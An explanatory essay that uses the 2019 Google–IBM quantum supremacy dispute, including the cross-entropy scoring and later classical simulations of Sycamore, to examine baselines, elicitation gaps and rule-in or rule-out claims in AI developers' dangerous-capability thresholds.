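# Contested capability thresholds: what the 2019 quantum supremacy dispute implies for AI dangerous-capability evaluations

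## Capability thresholds and the comparisons behind them

On 23 October 2019, Google announced that its experimental quantum computer, Sycamore, had finished in 200 seconds a calculation that would take the world's best supercomputer 10,000 years, and called this "quantum supremacy". IBM, which had built the supercomputer, had responded two days earlier that it would need only 2.5 days. Several experts told Nautilus (*Google and IBM Clash Over Milestone Quantum Computing Experiment*, 2019) that IBM was probably right about the time, and one said the exact time was not very important.

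Companies that build AI models now publish claims of a similar form. They name in advance a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, for instance in helping people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, and later announce whether a new model has reached it. Such a level is a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that a conclusion or a safeguard follows. The 2019 dispute raises two questions about all such announcements, namely what the claimant compared the system with and how hard anyone tried to get a good result from each side of the comparison.

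### A comparison with two sides

A threshold claim compares the system whose capability is in question with a baseline, meaning what people can achieve on the same task without that system. Someone has to measure or estimate both. Google ran the task on its Sycamore quantum computer and estimated how long Summit, the IBM supercomputer, would take. IBM's reply disputed only that estimate, yet it cut the claimed speed-up from about 1.6 billion times to about 1,100 times.

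For AI models, the difference between the two sides is usually called uplift, meaning the gain in people's performance from access to a model, measured against a stated baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study at Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some non-experts wrote plans with a model's help, others used only an ordinary internet search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The measured uplift is the difference in grades.

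Both grades depend on effort. Suppose that people without the model could score B on some task if they used the best methods open to them, and that people with the model could score S if they got everything out of it. The evaluator never sees those two numbers. The evaluator sees b and s, the scores that two particular groups managed in the time they had, and each is likely to fall short of what was possible. The true uplift is S − B and the measured uplift is s − b, so the error is

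(S − B) − (s − b) = (S − s) − (B − b).

Evaluators will underestimate uplift if they put too little work into the model, and overestimate it if they put too little into the baseline. If they do both, the errors may happen to cancel. For example, if the true scores are 70 for the model and 60 for the baseline, but the evaluators measure 50 and 40, the uplift is 10 in both cases. A later evaluator who improves only one of the two measurements will then report a quite different uplift.

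Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, and it includes prompting, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Much of this work goes into scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory, divides up the task and checks its output. The elicitation gap, S − s, is the difference between what an evaluation got out of a model and what a better effort would get. The remedy for the other term, B − b, is a strengthened baseline, which someone has seriously tried to improve with the best known methods and tools before making the comparison.

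Developers have sometimes left out basic steps on the model's side of the comparison. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, admitted in an October 2024 entry in its log of safety policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques", such as running the model several times and keeping the best answer, or asking it to reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a large elicitation gap was low. That may well have been right, but the direct way to measure the gap is to run the evaluations with the missing techniques.

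Some people will have more time and stronger motives to draw out a model's capabilities than even a careful evaluator has. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing its models with suitable scaffolding and extra computing power, since others will build such systems around them. It also says that outsiders may put "significantly more effort" into elicitation than the company's own risk assessors do, so the assessors should err on the side of caution.

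### Ruling in and ruling out

A rule-in claim is a claim that a system has reached a threshold. Google's 2019 announcement of quantum supremacy was one. Anthropic made one about AI on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its share prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment, in which the company said it had determined that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

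A rule-out claim is a claim that a system stays below a threshold however it is used. For example, Anthropic concluded in the *System Card* for its September 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that the model does not cross "CB-2", the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The company based this conclusion on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

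An evaluator can rule a capability in with one sound demonstration, after which the claim's weak point is the baseline, which IBM challenged in the 2019 dispute. To rule a capability out, the evaluator has to argue that untried improvements to the prompt, scaffolding or training would not have changed the result. This becomes harder to argue as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that for an earlier version of its AI research threshold, "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

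A critic of a rule-out claim can also ask what result would have counted as a failure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next release, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the new model belonged below CB-2 but complained that readers could not tell what higher score would have put it above that threshold. Outsiders cannot check the developer's judgment without that number.

Developers do not always commit to one claim or the other. CB-1, the threshold below CB-2, covers help with known types of chemical and biological weapon. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, so it applies the safeguards as though its recent models did. This precaution does not establish that the models have the capability. OpenAI, by contrast, made a tentative rule-in claim in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026),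 where it disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, "may meet" its highest cybersecurity threshold.

It also matters which system a claim is about. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before its 10 November filing. In the card, it judged that the model had not met the same research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The card covered only that model. Anthropic based the filing on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models.

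### How developers word their thresholds

Developers set out their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from the most capable ("frontier") models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first shared element in the comparison is capability thresholds, which METR describes as the points at which particular capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations".

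The wording now has some legal weight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Developers who sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Some companies now keep a separate document for these purposes, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with its older policy. When Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks as they then stood, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

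Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its staff set each level by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum set of capabilities it would need to do so. They also set an "alert threshold" below each level, meant to give warning before the next full assessment. In its general definition, Google says a model at a critical level may pose "heightened risk", but it does not say what that risk is being compared with.

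Other developers are more explicit, but only for some of their thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in August 2026. The table shows thresholds from both beside the definition Gupta and colleagues use.

| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Baseline in the wording |
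|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | Match the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, through automation | None |
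| Anthropic: non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic: automated AI research, by the "acceleration" route | Double the rate of AI progress, plausibly through automation | The pace of progress without significant help from AI |
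| Gupta and colleagues: material uplift | Raise an adversary's capability | "Other publicly available research or tools" |

The dates in the last column can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT or anything like it, and that baseline stays fixed however good the free alternatives become. Gupta and colleagues' baseline changes over time. "Publicly available" tools now include capable models that anyone can download, unless the evaluator excludes them. Their own study used a search engine as the baseline, which is narrower than their definition allows. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but fail to show material uplift under the other definition.

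Where a developer states no baseline, readers have to supply one. Anthropic's threshold uses the phrase "significantly help" but does not specify the comparison. A model might give an undergraduate in biology significant help compared with a library, some compared with a search engine, and next to none compared with last year's model. This ambiguity may be partly why the company finds it so hard to say whether its models have crossed the threshold. OpenAI's phrase "existing bottlenecks" leaves a similar gap because it has no date attached. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires every risk it tracks to be new compared with existing tools, "e.g., available as of 2021". A reader could apply that year to the cybersecurity threshold, but OpenAI has not written it there.

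A baseline can be very hard to measure even when the threshold's text states it. For automated AI research, Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace of progress means. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings about that much. The developer must compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. The fastest past pace is on record, but the developer can't observe the pace it would now have without AI's contributions, because its researchers already use AI.

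Small differences in that estimate can change the verdict. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. At 1.97, a baseline pace 2% slower than the one assumed would push the factor past 2.

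### What "supremacy" meant

The physicist John Preskill coined the phrase "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for the point at which a quantum computer surpasses even the best supercomputer. Many people now prefer "quantum advantage", which means the same thing here. Preskill's definition includes a baseline, but Nautilus reported that experts came to read it differently. An ordinary, or classical, computer can do any calculation that a quantum computer can, given enough time, so most experts took supremacy to mean a calculation that no classical computer can match for practical purposes. "Practical" is as vague as "significantly". A calculation that takes ten thousand years is plainly impractical, but whether one that takes two and a half days is practical depends on who needs the result.

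People expected the gap to be so large because a full description of a quantum computer's state doubles in size with each qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, that is added. A classical bit is either 0 or 1. Describing one qubit takes two numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, which together fix the probability of reading each value. Two qubits have four possible readings (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a full description needs a number for each, because the qubits can be linked so that describing them separately doesn't capture the pair. Three qubits need eight numbers and n qubits need 2^n, so the 53 qubits Google used need about nine quadrillion.

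A quantum circuit is a sequence of elementary operations, usually on one or two qubits at a time, that change the numbers describing the qubits' state. Measuring the qubits at the end gives a single string of zeros and ones. Google's task, random circuit sampling, was to produce many such strings with the probabilities set by a randomly chosen circuit. The most direct way to imitate this on a classical machine is to store all the numbers and update them at every operation, but each additional qubit doubles how many there are. The Summit supercomputer filled the area of two basketball courts, and in Nautilus' illustration, a classical machine would have to cover a city to match 70 qubits.

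Because of this growth, William Fefferman, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, could tell the magazine that the time estimate mattered little. In his view, Google had shown a different way of computing, in which the resources needed rise slowly with the size of the problem, while nobody had evidence that a classical computer could avoid the exponential rise. But the need for 2^n numbers comes from one particular classical method. That nobody knew a more efficient one in 2019 reflected how hard people had looked, and a rate of growth does not determine how long a single job on 53 qubits has to take.

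## Google's 2019 claim and its 10,000-year estimate

To estimate how hard that job was, Google's researchers had to run it on Sycamore, show that the output was more than noise, and work out how long a classical computer would need to produce the same output. Martinis and Boixo (2019) announced the result in *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, a post on Google's research blog, on the day the paper came out in *Nature*. Arute, Arya and colleagues (2019) set out the working over more than sixty pages in the *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"*. They measured the quantum computer's performance directly where they could, but extrapolated most of the classical figures.

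### The experiment

Sycamore had 54 qubits in a square grid, but one was broken, so the experiment used 53. Each circuit ran in cycles. In each cycle, the machine first applied an elementary operation, or gate, to every qubit. Each qubit's gate was chosen at random from three types, excluding the type used on that qubit in the previous cycle. The machine then applied two-qubit gates to certain pairs of neighbours, which changed from cycle to cycle in a fixed order. The hardest circuits had 20 cycles, with 1,113 one-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates. The machine took about 200 seconds to run one of these circuits a million times, reading out all 53 qubits each time.

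Even a perfect machine would produce some strings more often than others, because quantum effects reinforce some and nearly cancel others. Arute and colleagues compare the resulting pattern to the bright and dark speckles in laser light. Errors make the distribution more even. With nine quadrillion possible strings and a million samples, hardly any string appears even twice, so counting how often each one appears can't reveal the pattern.

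### Scoring the samples

Three years before the experiment, Boixo (2016), in *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices*, had proposed a way round this problem. A classical computer works out the ideal probability of each string that the quantum machine produced, meaning the chance that an error-free machine would have had of producing it. If the machine is following the right pattern, its strings should be likelier than average. Google used a simple version of this test, the linear cross-entropy score, or XEB:

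XEB = 2^n × (mean ideal probability of the sampled strings) − 1,

where n is the number of qubits. There are 2^n possible strings, so their average ideal probability is 1/2^n, and strings picked blindly score 0.

In a two-qubit example, the four possible output strings have ideal probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. A perfect sampler produces each string with its ideal probability, so the mean ideal probability of its output is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.345, and it scores 4 × 0.345 − 1 = 0.38. A machine that outputs noise produces each string a quarter of the time, which gives a mean of 0.25 and a score of 0. A machine that samples perfectly half the time and outputs noise the other half scores 0.19, halfway between the two.

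The score therefore measures what share of the output is good, as long as we know what a perfect machine would score. Physicists call this share the fidelity. A high score doesn't by itself prove honest sampling, since a machine that printed the first string every time would score 1.

For large random circuits, a perfect score is close to 1 because the ideal probabilities follow the Porter-Thomas distribution. If x is a string's ideal probability divided by the average, the share of strings with a value near x is proportional to e^(−x). About 37% of strings are therefore more likely than average, and a perfect machine produces one of them about 74% of the time. Because the machine picks strings in proportion to x, the average x of its output is the integral of x² e^(−x) from zero to infinity, which is 2. The score is this average minus 1, which gives 1. Arute and colleagues found that their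 circuits fitted the distribution once they had more than 12 cycles.

On that scale, Sycamore scored about 0.002 on the hardest circuits, which means that roughly one string in 450 behaved as though it came from a perfect machine and the rest were noise. The individual parts were good for their time, with average error rates of 0.16% for one-qubit gates and 0.62% for two-qubit gates when all the qubits were running together. But each circuit had more than 1,500 gates, and one error is usually enough to spoil a run. Readout added more errors. In a separate test, the machine read all 53 qubits correctly only 13.6% of the time.

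Distinguishing such a low score from zero takes many samples. The statistical uncertainty with N samples is about 1/√N, so the million strings sampled in 200 seconds would measure the score only to within about ±0.001. The team pooled 30 million strings from ten circuits, which would take about 100 minutes to sample at the same rate, and reported a score of 0.00224 ± 0.00021 after allowing for drift in the machine.

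### Checking circuits that nobody could simulate

Computing the score requires the ideal probability of each sampled string, and finding those probabilities takes the kind of classical simulation that Google said was out of reach. LaRose (2024) explains in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* that the team therefore had to estimate the score for its hardest circuits. Boixo had foreseen this in 2016 and suggested measuring the score where simulation was possible and extrapolating from there.

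The extrapolation relied on the arrangement of a circuit's gates mattering much more to a classical simulation than to a quantum computer. A quantum computer's errors depend mostly on the number and quality of its gates, so a circuit with nearly the same gates in an arrangement that is easier to simulate should get nearly the same score. The time needed to simulate a circuit classically depends heavily on the arrangement. For example, changing only the order in which neighbouring qubits interacted would increase the time for an exact check at 53 qubits and 14 cycles from about 5 hours to 4 years on a million processor cores.

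The team also simplified circuits by dividing the chip into two halves and removing gates that linked them. In "patch" circuits they removed all of these gates, scored the halves separately and multiplied the results. In "elided" circuits they removed only some of the earliest ones. For the hardest circuits, they removed 22 of the 430 two-qubit gates, leaving 13 that linked the halves.

Wherever the team could also score the full circuit, patch circuits typically scored within about 5% of it, and elided circuits averaged 1.01 times the full score, with a standard deviation of 5%. The team could also predict scores to within 10–20% by multiplying together the chances that each gate and readout would work without error. The reported 0.00224 is the score of the elided versions of the 53-qubit, 20-cycle circuits.

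This evidence is strong but indirect. Some error might in principle appear only when the two halves are fully linked, but Arute and colleagues judged that the 13 remaining gates linked them about as strongly as in the full circuit.

Google's researchers also said the experiment would fail unless it scored above 0.001, the score at which they estimated the classical computation would take 5,000 years. The measured score was about six standard deviations above that threshold. Readers could therefore tell what score was needed, which Mowshowitz complained they could not do with Anthropic's CB-2 judgment.

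### How the team reached 10,000 years

The direct method, called Schrödinger simulation, keeps track of all 2^n numbers. On one large cloud machine, the team simulated 32 qubits in 111 seconds and 38 qubits in 8,213 seconds, and the time roughly quadrupled with every two qubits added. On a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, they used nearly 100,000 cores and reached 43 qubits in about an hour before memory ran out. Even at two bytes per number, 53 qubits would need about 18 petabytes, and Arute and colleagues put the memory of the best supercomputers at under 3 petabytes.

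For larger circuits, the Google team used the hybrid Schrödinger-Feynman method, which needs much less memory but far more time. It cuts the chip into two halves, each small enough to simulate on an ordinary machine. The two-qubit gates that cross the cut link the halves, but each of these gates can be written as a sum of up to four terms that act on the two halves separately. Once the program has picked one term for each crossing gate, it can simulate the halves independently. Each set of choices is a "path", and adding up the results of all the paths gives the exact answer.

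The hardest circuits had 35 crossing gates. Of these, 31 had four terms each, and simplification reduced the other four to two terms each. That makes 4^31 × 2^4 paths, or about 7 × 10^19.

Sycamore's errors made the classical job easier. Its output had a fidelity of only about 0.2%, so a classical computer needed only that fidelity to match it. Adding up just 0.2% of the paths gives samples with roughly that fidelity, so the team divided its estimate of the computation required by 500.

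They then timed a small part of the work and multiplied. They bundled the paths into 4^30 jobs, about a billion billion, ran the first 1,000 on Google's cloud, and found that a job took 246 seconds on average. The total is

4^30 jobs × 0.002 × 246 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 core-hours.

Spread over a million cores, this comes to about 18,000 years. Arute and colleagues list it as 10,000 years, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. Their estimates for shorter circuits on 53 qubits were 2 hours at 12 cycles, 2 weeks at 14, 4 years at 16 and 175 years at 18. At Google's cloud prices, the 20-cycle job would have cost about $3.1 trillion.

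Timing only 1,000 of the billion billion jobs was probably the safest step in the estimate. The jobs are independent and very similar, so the last should take about as long as the first. The team believed that its figure was a lower bound, because jobs sharing a machine would slow each other down. That was reasonable for this program, but it did not establish a lower bound for the task, because someone might write a better program.

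### Where the estimate could fail

The 10,000-year estimate was for a hypothetical computer with a million ordinary processor cores, but the announcement referred to "the world's fastest supercomputer", which was then Summit. Each of Summit's 4,608 nodes had six graphics processors, but the program the team timed did not use graphics processors.

The team also decided against the direct method because the state of 53 qubits would not fit in memory. IBM's *On "quantum supremacy"* estimated that the job would take 2.5 days. LaRose explains that IBM reached this estimate with the direct method by using memory differently.

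Arute and colleagues already knew that they could make their own method 16 times faster by merging certain groups of three gates, which would have reduced the estimate from 10,000 years to about 600. They had not yet programmed this improvement. They disclosed it in the supplement, but the announcement gave only the 10,000-year figure.

A subtler problem with the choice of circuits is that the team designed the hard ones to resist one classical method in particular, and a different method might handle them much better. When two consecutive crossing gates share a qubit, a programmer can merge them into a single operation with four terms instead of sixteen. The team arranged the hard circuits to prevent this, and its rule against repeating a one-qubit gate blocked another simplification. This was fair, because the aim was to find a task that is hard for classical computers.

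The main alternative was a tensor network, which represents the circuit as connected arrays of numbers. A computer combines the arrays step by step until it has the number that determines a chosen string's probability. The time and memory this takes depend enormously on the order in which it combines them, and finding the best order is itself very hard.

The team tried this method on Summit. At 12 cycles, it could produce a million strings at a fidelity of about 0.5% in 1.29 hours. At 14 cycles, the team ran a small part of the job and extrapolated that the whole job would take 68 days. They judged the method impractical from 16 cycles on, because the arrays would exceed each node's memory and splitting them to fit would create far too much extra work.

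This judgment depended on how well Google's researchers had searched. They chose their order for combining the arrays "after considering several possibilities", and for a related method they used an automated search that ran for 30 minutes at a time. Neither search could rule out a much better order, and the first big improvement after IBM's reply came from finding better orders. Google had measured its own machine's score to within about 10%, but it could not put a similar margin of error on the gap between the best classical method it knew and the best one possible.

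Theory could not establish that margin either. Computer scientists had strong reasons to think that the computation a classical computer needs to sample from random circuits grows very fast with circuit size. But Arute and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical results "cannot be used directly to give concrete lower bounds" for a circuit of a fixed size.

The team also added a theorem about noise. It supports the view that, if errors spread the output evenly over all strings, a classical computer can save time only in proportion to the loss of fidelity. A rival could then cut the computing time by the factor of 500 but not much more. The theorem does not bound how long the exact calculation takes, and the team listed proving a lower bound on that time for random circuits as an open question.

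Later experiments face the same difficulty. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantum Advantage* that finding the best classical algorithm for a given quantum problem is often still an open research question. A claim of advantage is therefore always relative to the classical methods known at the time.

### What Google expected and what it released

Arute and colleagues at Google called the amount of classical computation required "a moving target" and wrote that what is impractical today may become tractable in ten years. Much like Fefferman, they thought the effect would be limited because the computation required grows exponentially with circuit size, so a somewhat larger circuit would be enough to restore the quantum computer's lead. But a larger circuit would not protect the claim about the 2019 experiment, whose circuits are fixed at 53 qubits and 20 cycles.

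In Signal Integrity Journal's *Achieving quantum supremacy*, Brooks Foxen, a graduate student on the team, said that better hardware and algorithms would probably reduce the 10,000-year estimate, but that a 1.5-billion-fold lead was enough for the team to stand by its claim. If classical computers doubled in speed every two years, they would need about 60 years to close that gap. A new algorithm can reduce it by many factors of ten at once, though, and IBM's estimate, if correct, had already reduced it by a factor of about 1.5 million.

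Google also released the circuits and the sampled strings in a public data repository, and its tensor-network program was open source. Challengers could therefore try to simulate the same circuits that Sycamore had run and compare their results with its output. LaRose reports that researchers generally do not count one early challenge as a refutation, partly because it used different circuits, with an easier two-qubit gate.

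## How classical methods caught up with Sycamore, 2019 to 2024

Google's researchers had set aside the direct method, which stores a number for every possible output string, because no supercomputer had enough memory for 53 qubits. IBM replied that a supercomputer could also store the numbers on disk. It only estimated how long this would take, but over the next five years other groups found ways to run the full job, and in 2024 one of them finished it faster than Sycamore had.

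### IBM's reply

Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, started from the size of the problem. The state of 53 qubits has 2^53 amplitudes, the numbers that determine how likely each string is. At 8 bytes each, they take up

2^53 × 8 bytes ≈ 7.2 × 10^16 bytes,

or 72 petabytes. That was far too much for Summit's memory, but the machine also had 250 petabytes of disk space.

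Disks are much slower than memory, so the program has to use them as rarely as possible. A gate mixes the amplitudes only of strings that match on every qubit it doesn't act on. The program can therefore fix the values of eight qubits, load the 2^45 amplitudes that share those values, which fit in memory, and apply several cycles of gates to the other 45 qubits. It does this for all 256 settings of the eight qubits and writes the results to disk. Then it fixes eight different qubits and repeats the process. A 20-cycle circuit needs three writes and two reads of the full state, which take about 45 of the estimated 61 hours (2.55 days). Passing data between the machine's nodes takes another 12 hours, and the arithmetic takes only 4 hours.

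With this method, each extra cycle adds roughly the same amount of time. Pednault and colleagues estimated 1.6 days for a 14-cycle circuit and 6.5 days for a 36-cycle circuit. Google's estimates had risen from 2 weeks at 14 cycles to 10,000 years at 20, so the steep rise came from Google's method rather than from the task. Extra qubits are a bigger problem for IBM's method because each one doubles the disk space needed. A 54-qubit circuit would take 5.8 days, but a 55-qubit circuit would not fit on Summit's disks.

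Even if IBM was right that its method would take 2.5 days, Sycamore was still 1,080 times as fast, at 200 seconds. That ratio slightly overstates Sycamore's advantage, because IBM's method would give the exact probability of every string, which would allow any number of noiseless samples, whereas nearly all of Sycamore's output was noise.

Pednault and colleagues say they did not run the computation. They took timings from an earlier 45-qubit simulation on a different supercomputer, scaled them by the two machines' benchmark speeds, and added IBM's internal measurements of disk and network speed. IBM called the result a "conservative, worst-case estimate", but in *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), a rival group at Alibaba, thought it relied on optimistic assumptions that nobody could judge without tests on a real device. Both groups were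 proposing simulations for a machine that had other work to do, and no run ever settled the disagreement.

Google stood by its estimate of 10,000 years, according to Quanta Magazine (2019). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature*, wrote in *Quantum supremacy*, a blog post from the day of Google's announcement, that he saw "little reason to doubt" IBM's analysis. He still agreed with Google's conclusion, and pointed out that a lead of about 1,200 times (he counted Sycamore's time as three minutes) was still large. By his count, Sycamore had used about 5 billion gates, while IBM's method would need 2 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, 40 billion times as many.

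IBM held that Google had not reached supremacy, because a classical computer could do the task. Aaronson cared more about how the gap would grow. Two more qubits would exceed Summit's capacity for the disk method, and 60 qubits would require 33 Summits. He compared supremacy to the eradication of measles, which people could achieve, lose for a while and achieve again. He advised anyone claiming supremacy to leave a margin, because classical algorithms were likely to improve.

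### Three grades of rebuttal

LaRose sorts the attacks on quantum claims into three grades. A challenge is work that greatly reduces the time a classical computer needs or casts doubt on another part of the experiment. A weak refutation gives evidence that classical computers expected in the near future could match the experiment. A strong refutation is a completed classical run that was faster than the quantum computer.

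IBM's paper is a challenge on this scale. LaRose adds that it "appears to be unsubstantiated", since nobody had carried out the computation in the five years after the paper was published. That is a fair description, but the lack of a run is little evidence of whether the estimate was right. By 2021 there was hardly any reason to test it, because other methods needed much less computation.

### Doing the same sum in a better order

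The classical methods that caught up with Sycamore used tensor networks, which Google had judged impractical for circuits of 16 or more cycles. The amount of computation they need depends on the order in which the program combines ("contracts") the network's few hundred arrays, two at a time.

Multiplying three tables of numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose A has 10 rows and 1,000 columns, B has 1,000 rows and 10 columns, and C has 10 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A by B takes 100,000 multiplications and leaves a table of only 100 entries, and multiplying that table by C takes another 100,000. Multiplying B by C first takes 10 million multiplications and leaves a table of a million entries, and multiplying A by that table takes another 10 million. Even with only three tables, the second order takes 100 times as many multiplications to get the same result.

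In February 2020, Johnnie Gray and Stefanos Kourtis published a better way to search for good contraction orders. Their program divides the network into clusters with as few connections between them as possible, finds an order within each cluster, and then joins the clusters. LaRose reports that they estimated 195 days for Google's task on Summit, assuming the machine ran at 68% of its peak speed. Gray had proposed a cleverer way of contracting tensor networks in a talk before IBM's reply appeared. Aaronson wrote in October 2019 that this method did not look competitive for large numbers of samples, partly because it would have to repeat the whole calculation for each independent string.

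Sycamore's noise made that objection much weaker. Only about 0.2% of its output was good, so a classical rival just had to compute some 2,000 good strings and add 998,000 random ones. Huang and colleagues at Alibaba used this shortcut too. They noticed that nearly all the work in a good order lies along one path, the "stem", where a single large array is combined with many small ones in turn. By concentrating their search on that path, they cut the time for a near-perfect string to about 14 minutes on a cluster comparable to Summit, or just under 20 days for 2,000 strings.

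They also relied on slicing, which keeps the arrays small enough for the available memory. Two connected arrays share an index that can be 0 or 1. The program can contract the network once with that index fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then add the two results. Each contraction needs less memory, but the program repeats some work. Slicing 20 indices splits the calculation into about a million jobs that different processors can do without communicating.

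Slicing also makes the estimates more trustworthy. Because the jobs are almost identical, Huang and colleagues could time a few on real hardware and multiply, much as Google had done with its own method. This is better evidence than IBM had, but it is still an extrapolation. They also extrapolated their most striking figure, 264 seconds for three million samples from the 14-cycle circuits, which is about half of Sycamore's time. LaRose, who grades the paper as a challenge, quotes their estimate of 12 hours for the 20-cycle circuits. That estimate assumes processors working at full theoretical speed, but on the 14-cycle circuits they reached only about 15% of it.

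### From estimates to completed runs

Until 2021, apparently nobody had computed the probability of any string from the 20-cycle circuits. In *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*, Pan and Zhang (2021) computed the probabilities of two million strings in about five days on just 60 graphics processors (GPUs).

Pan and Zhang got many outputs from one calculation. Earlier programs had left about six of the 53 output qubits "open", which yields the amplitudes of 64 related strings with little more computation than one requires. Pan and Zhang looked for a contraction order that divides the network into a large "head" and a small "tail", with 21 open qubits all in the tail. The program contracts the computationally heavy head once and reuses the result for each of the 2^21 settings of the open qubits.

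However, all of these strings have the same values on the other 32 qubits, which Pan and Zhang set to 0. Sycamore performed a different task, because it drew its samples from all nine quadrillion strings. Pan and Zhang acknowledged that Google's samples were uncorrelated and that its hardware was much faster. To get independent strings with their program, they would have had to repeat the head calculation thousands of times.

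Their samples nonetheless had a cross-entropy score of 0.739, over 300 times Sycamore's. They got it by keeping only the likeliest million of the two million strings. The effect is easy to work out. Under the Porter-Thomas distribution, the likeliest fraction α of strings consists of those whose probability is more than ln(1/α) times the average. The mean probability within that group is ln(1/α) + 1 times the average, so the group scores

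XEB = ln(1/α).

Keeping the most likely million of 2.1 million strings gives a score of ln(2.1), or about 0.74. The score therefore reflects a selection that a classical program can make because it computes each string's probability. A quantum computer outputs only the strings, so it can't select the likely ones.

In November 2021, a little over two years after Google's announcement, the same two researchers and a colleague removed the correlations. In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) chose about a million unrelated groups of 64 strings in advance and computed the amplitudes of all the strings in a single contraction. They then drew one string from each group according to its probability, which gave them about a million independent samples.

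Doing that contraction exactly would have taken too much computation, so they deliberately lowered the simulation's fidelity. They cut eight connections between arrays, in places where the cuts made the rest much easier to compute. Each cut halved the fidelity, because it kept the term where the shared index is 0 and dropped the term where it is 1. The eight cuts together left a fidelity of 1/2^8, or 0.0039. Google had similarly allowed for noise in its own estimate by counting only 0.2% of the paths.

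Pan and colleagues made some further cuts that barely lowered the fidelity. Google had tuned its two-qubit gate to be as hard as possible for classical methods that split the gate into four terms, but the same tuning made the gate easier to simplify with their method. Once they fixed one of the gate's inputs, one term was much larger than the other, so they could drop the smaller one. Doing this at 21 gates lowered the fidelity by only about 4% in total, to 0.0037, which was still above Sycamore's 0.0022.

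The run took about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. Pan and colleagues estimated that an exascale supercomputer, which does at least 10^18 operations a second, could finish in a few dozen seconds. That estimate is idealized, since their own code ran at about 19% of the GPUs' peak speed. LaRose finds the estimate believable enough to call the paper a weak refutation.

### Faster than Sycamore

The first classical run to beat Sycamore's time was published in June 2024, although LaRose notes that the work was complete by August 2023. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (*Leapfrogging Sycamore*, 2024) produced three million uncorrelated samples in 86.4 seconds on 1,432 GPUs, while Sycamore needs 600 seconds for the same number. Part of the gain came from linking eight GPUs to share 640 gigabytes of memory. With more memory, a program needs less slicing and repeats less work. Zhao and colleagues report an overall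 speed-up of about 11 times from this step.

The rest of the gain is more debatable. For each sample, the program computed approximate probabilities for 1,024 related strings, then favoured the likeliest strings instead of drawing at random. By the formula above, keeping one string in 1,024 multiplies the score by ln(1,024), or about 7. The team could therefore aim for Sycamore's score of 0.002 with 0.03% of the full calculation instead of 0.2%.

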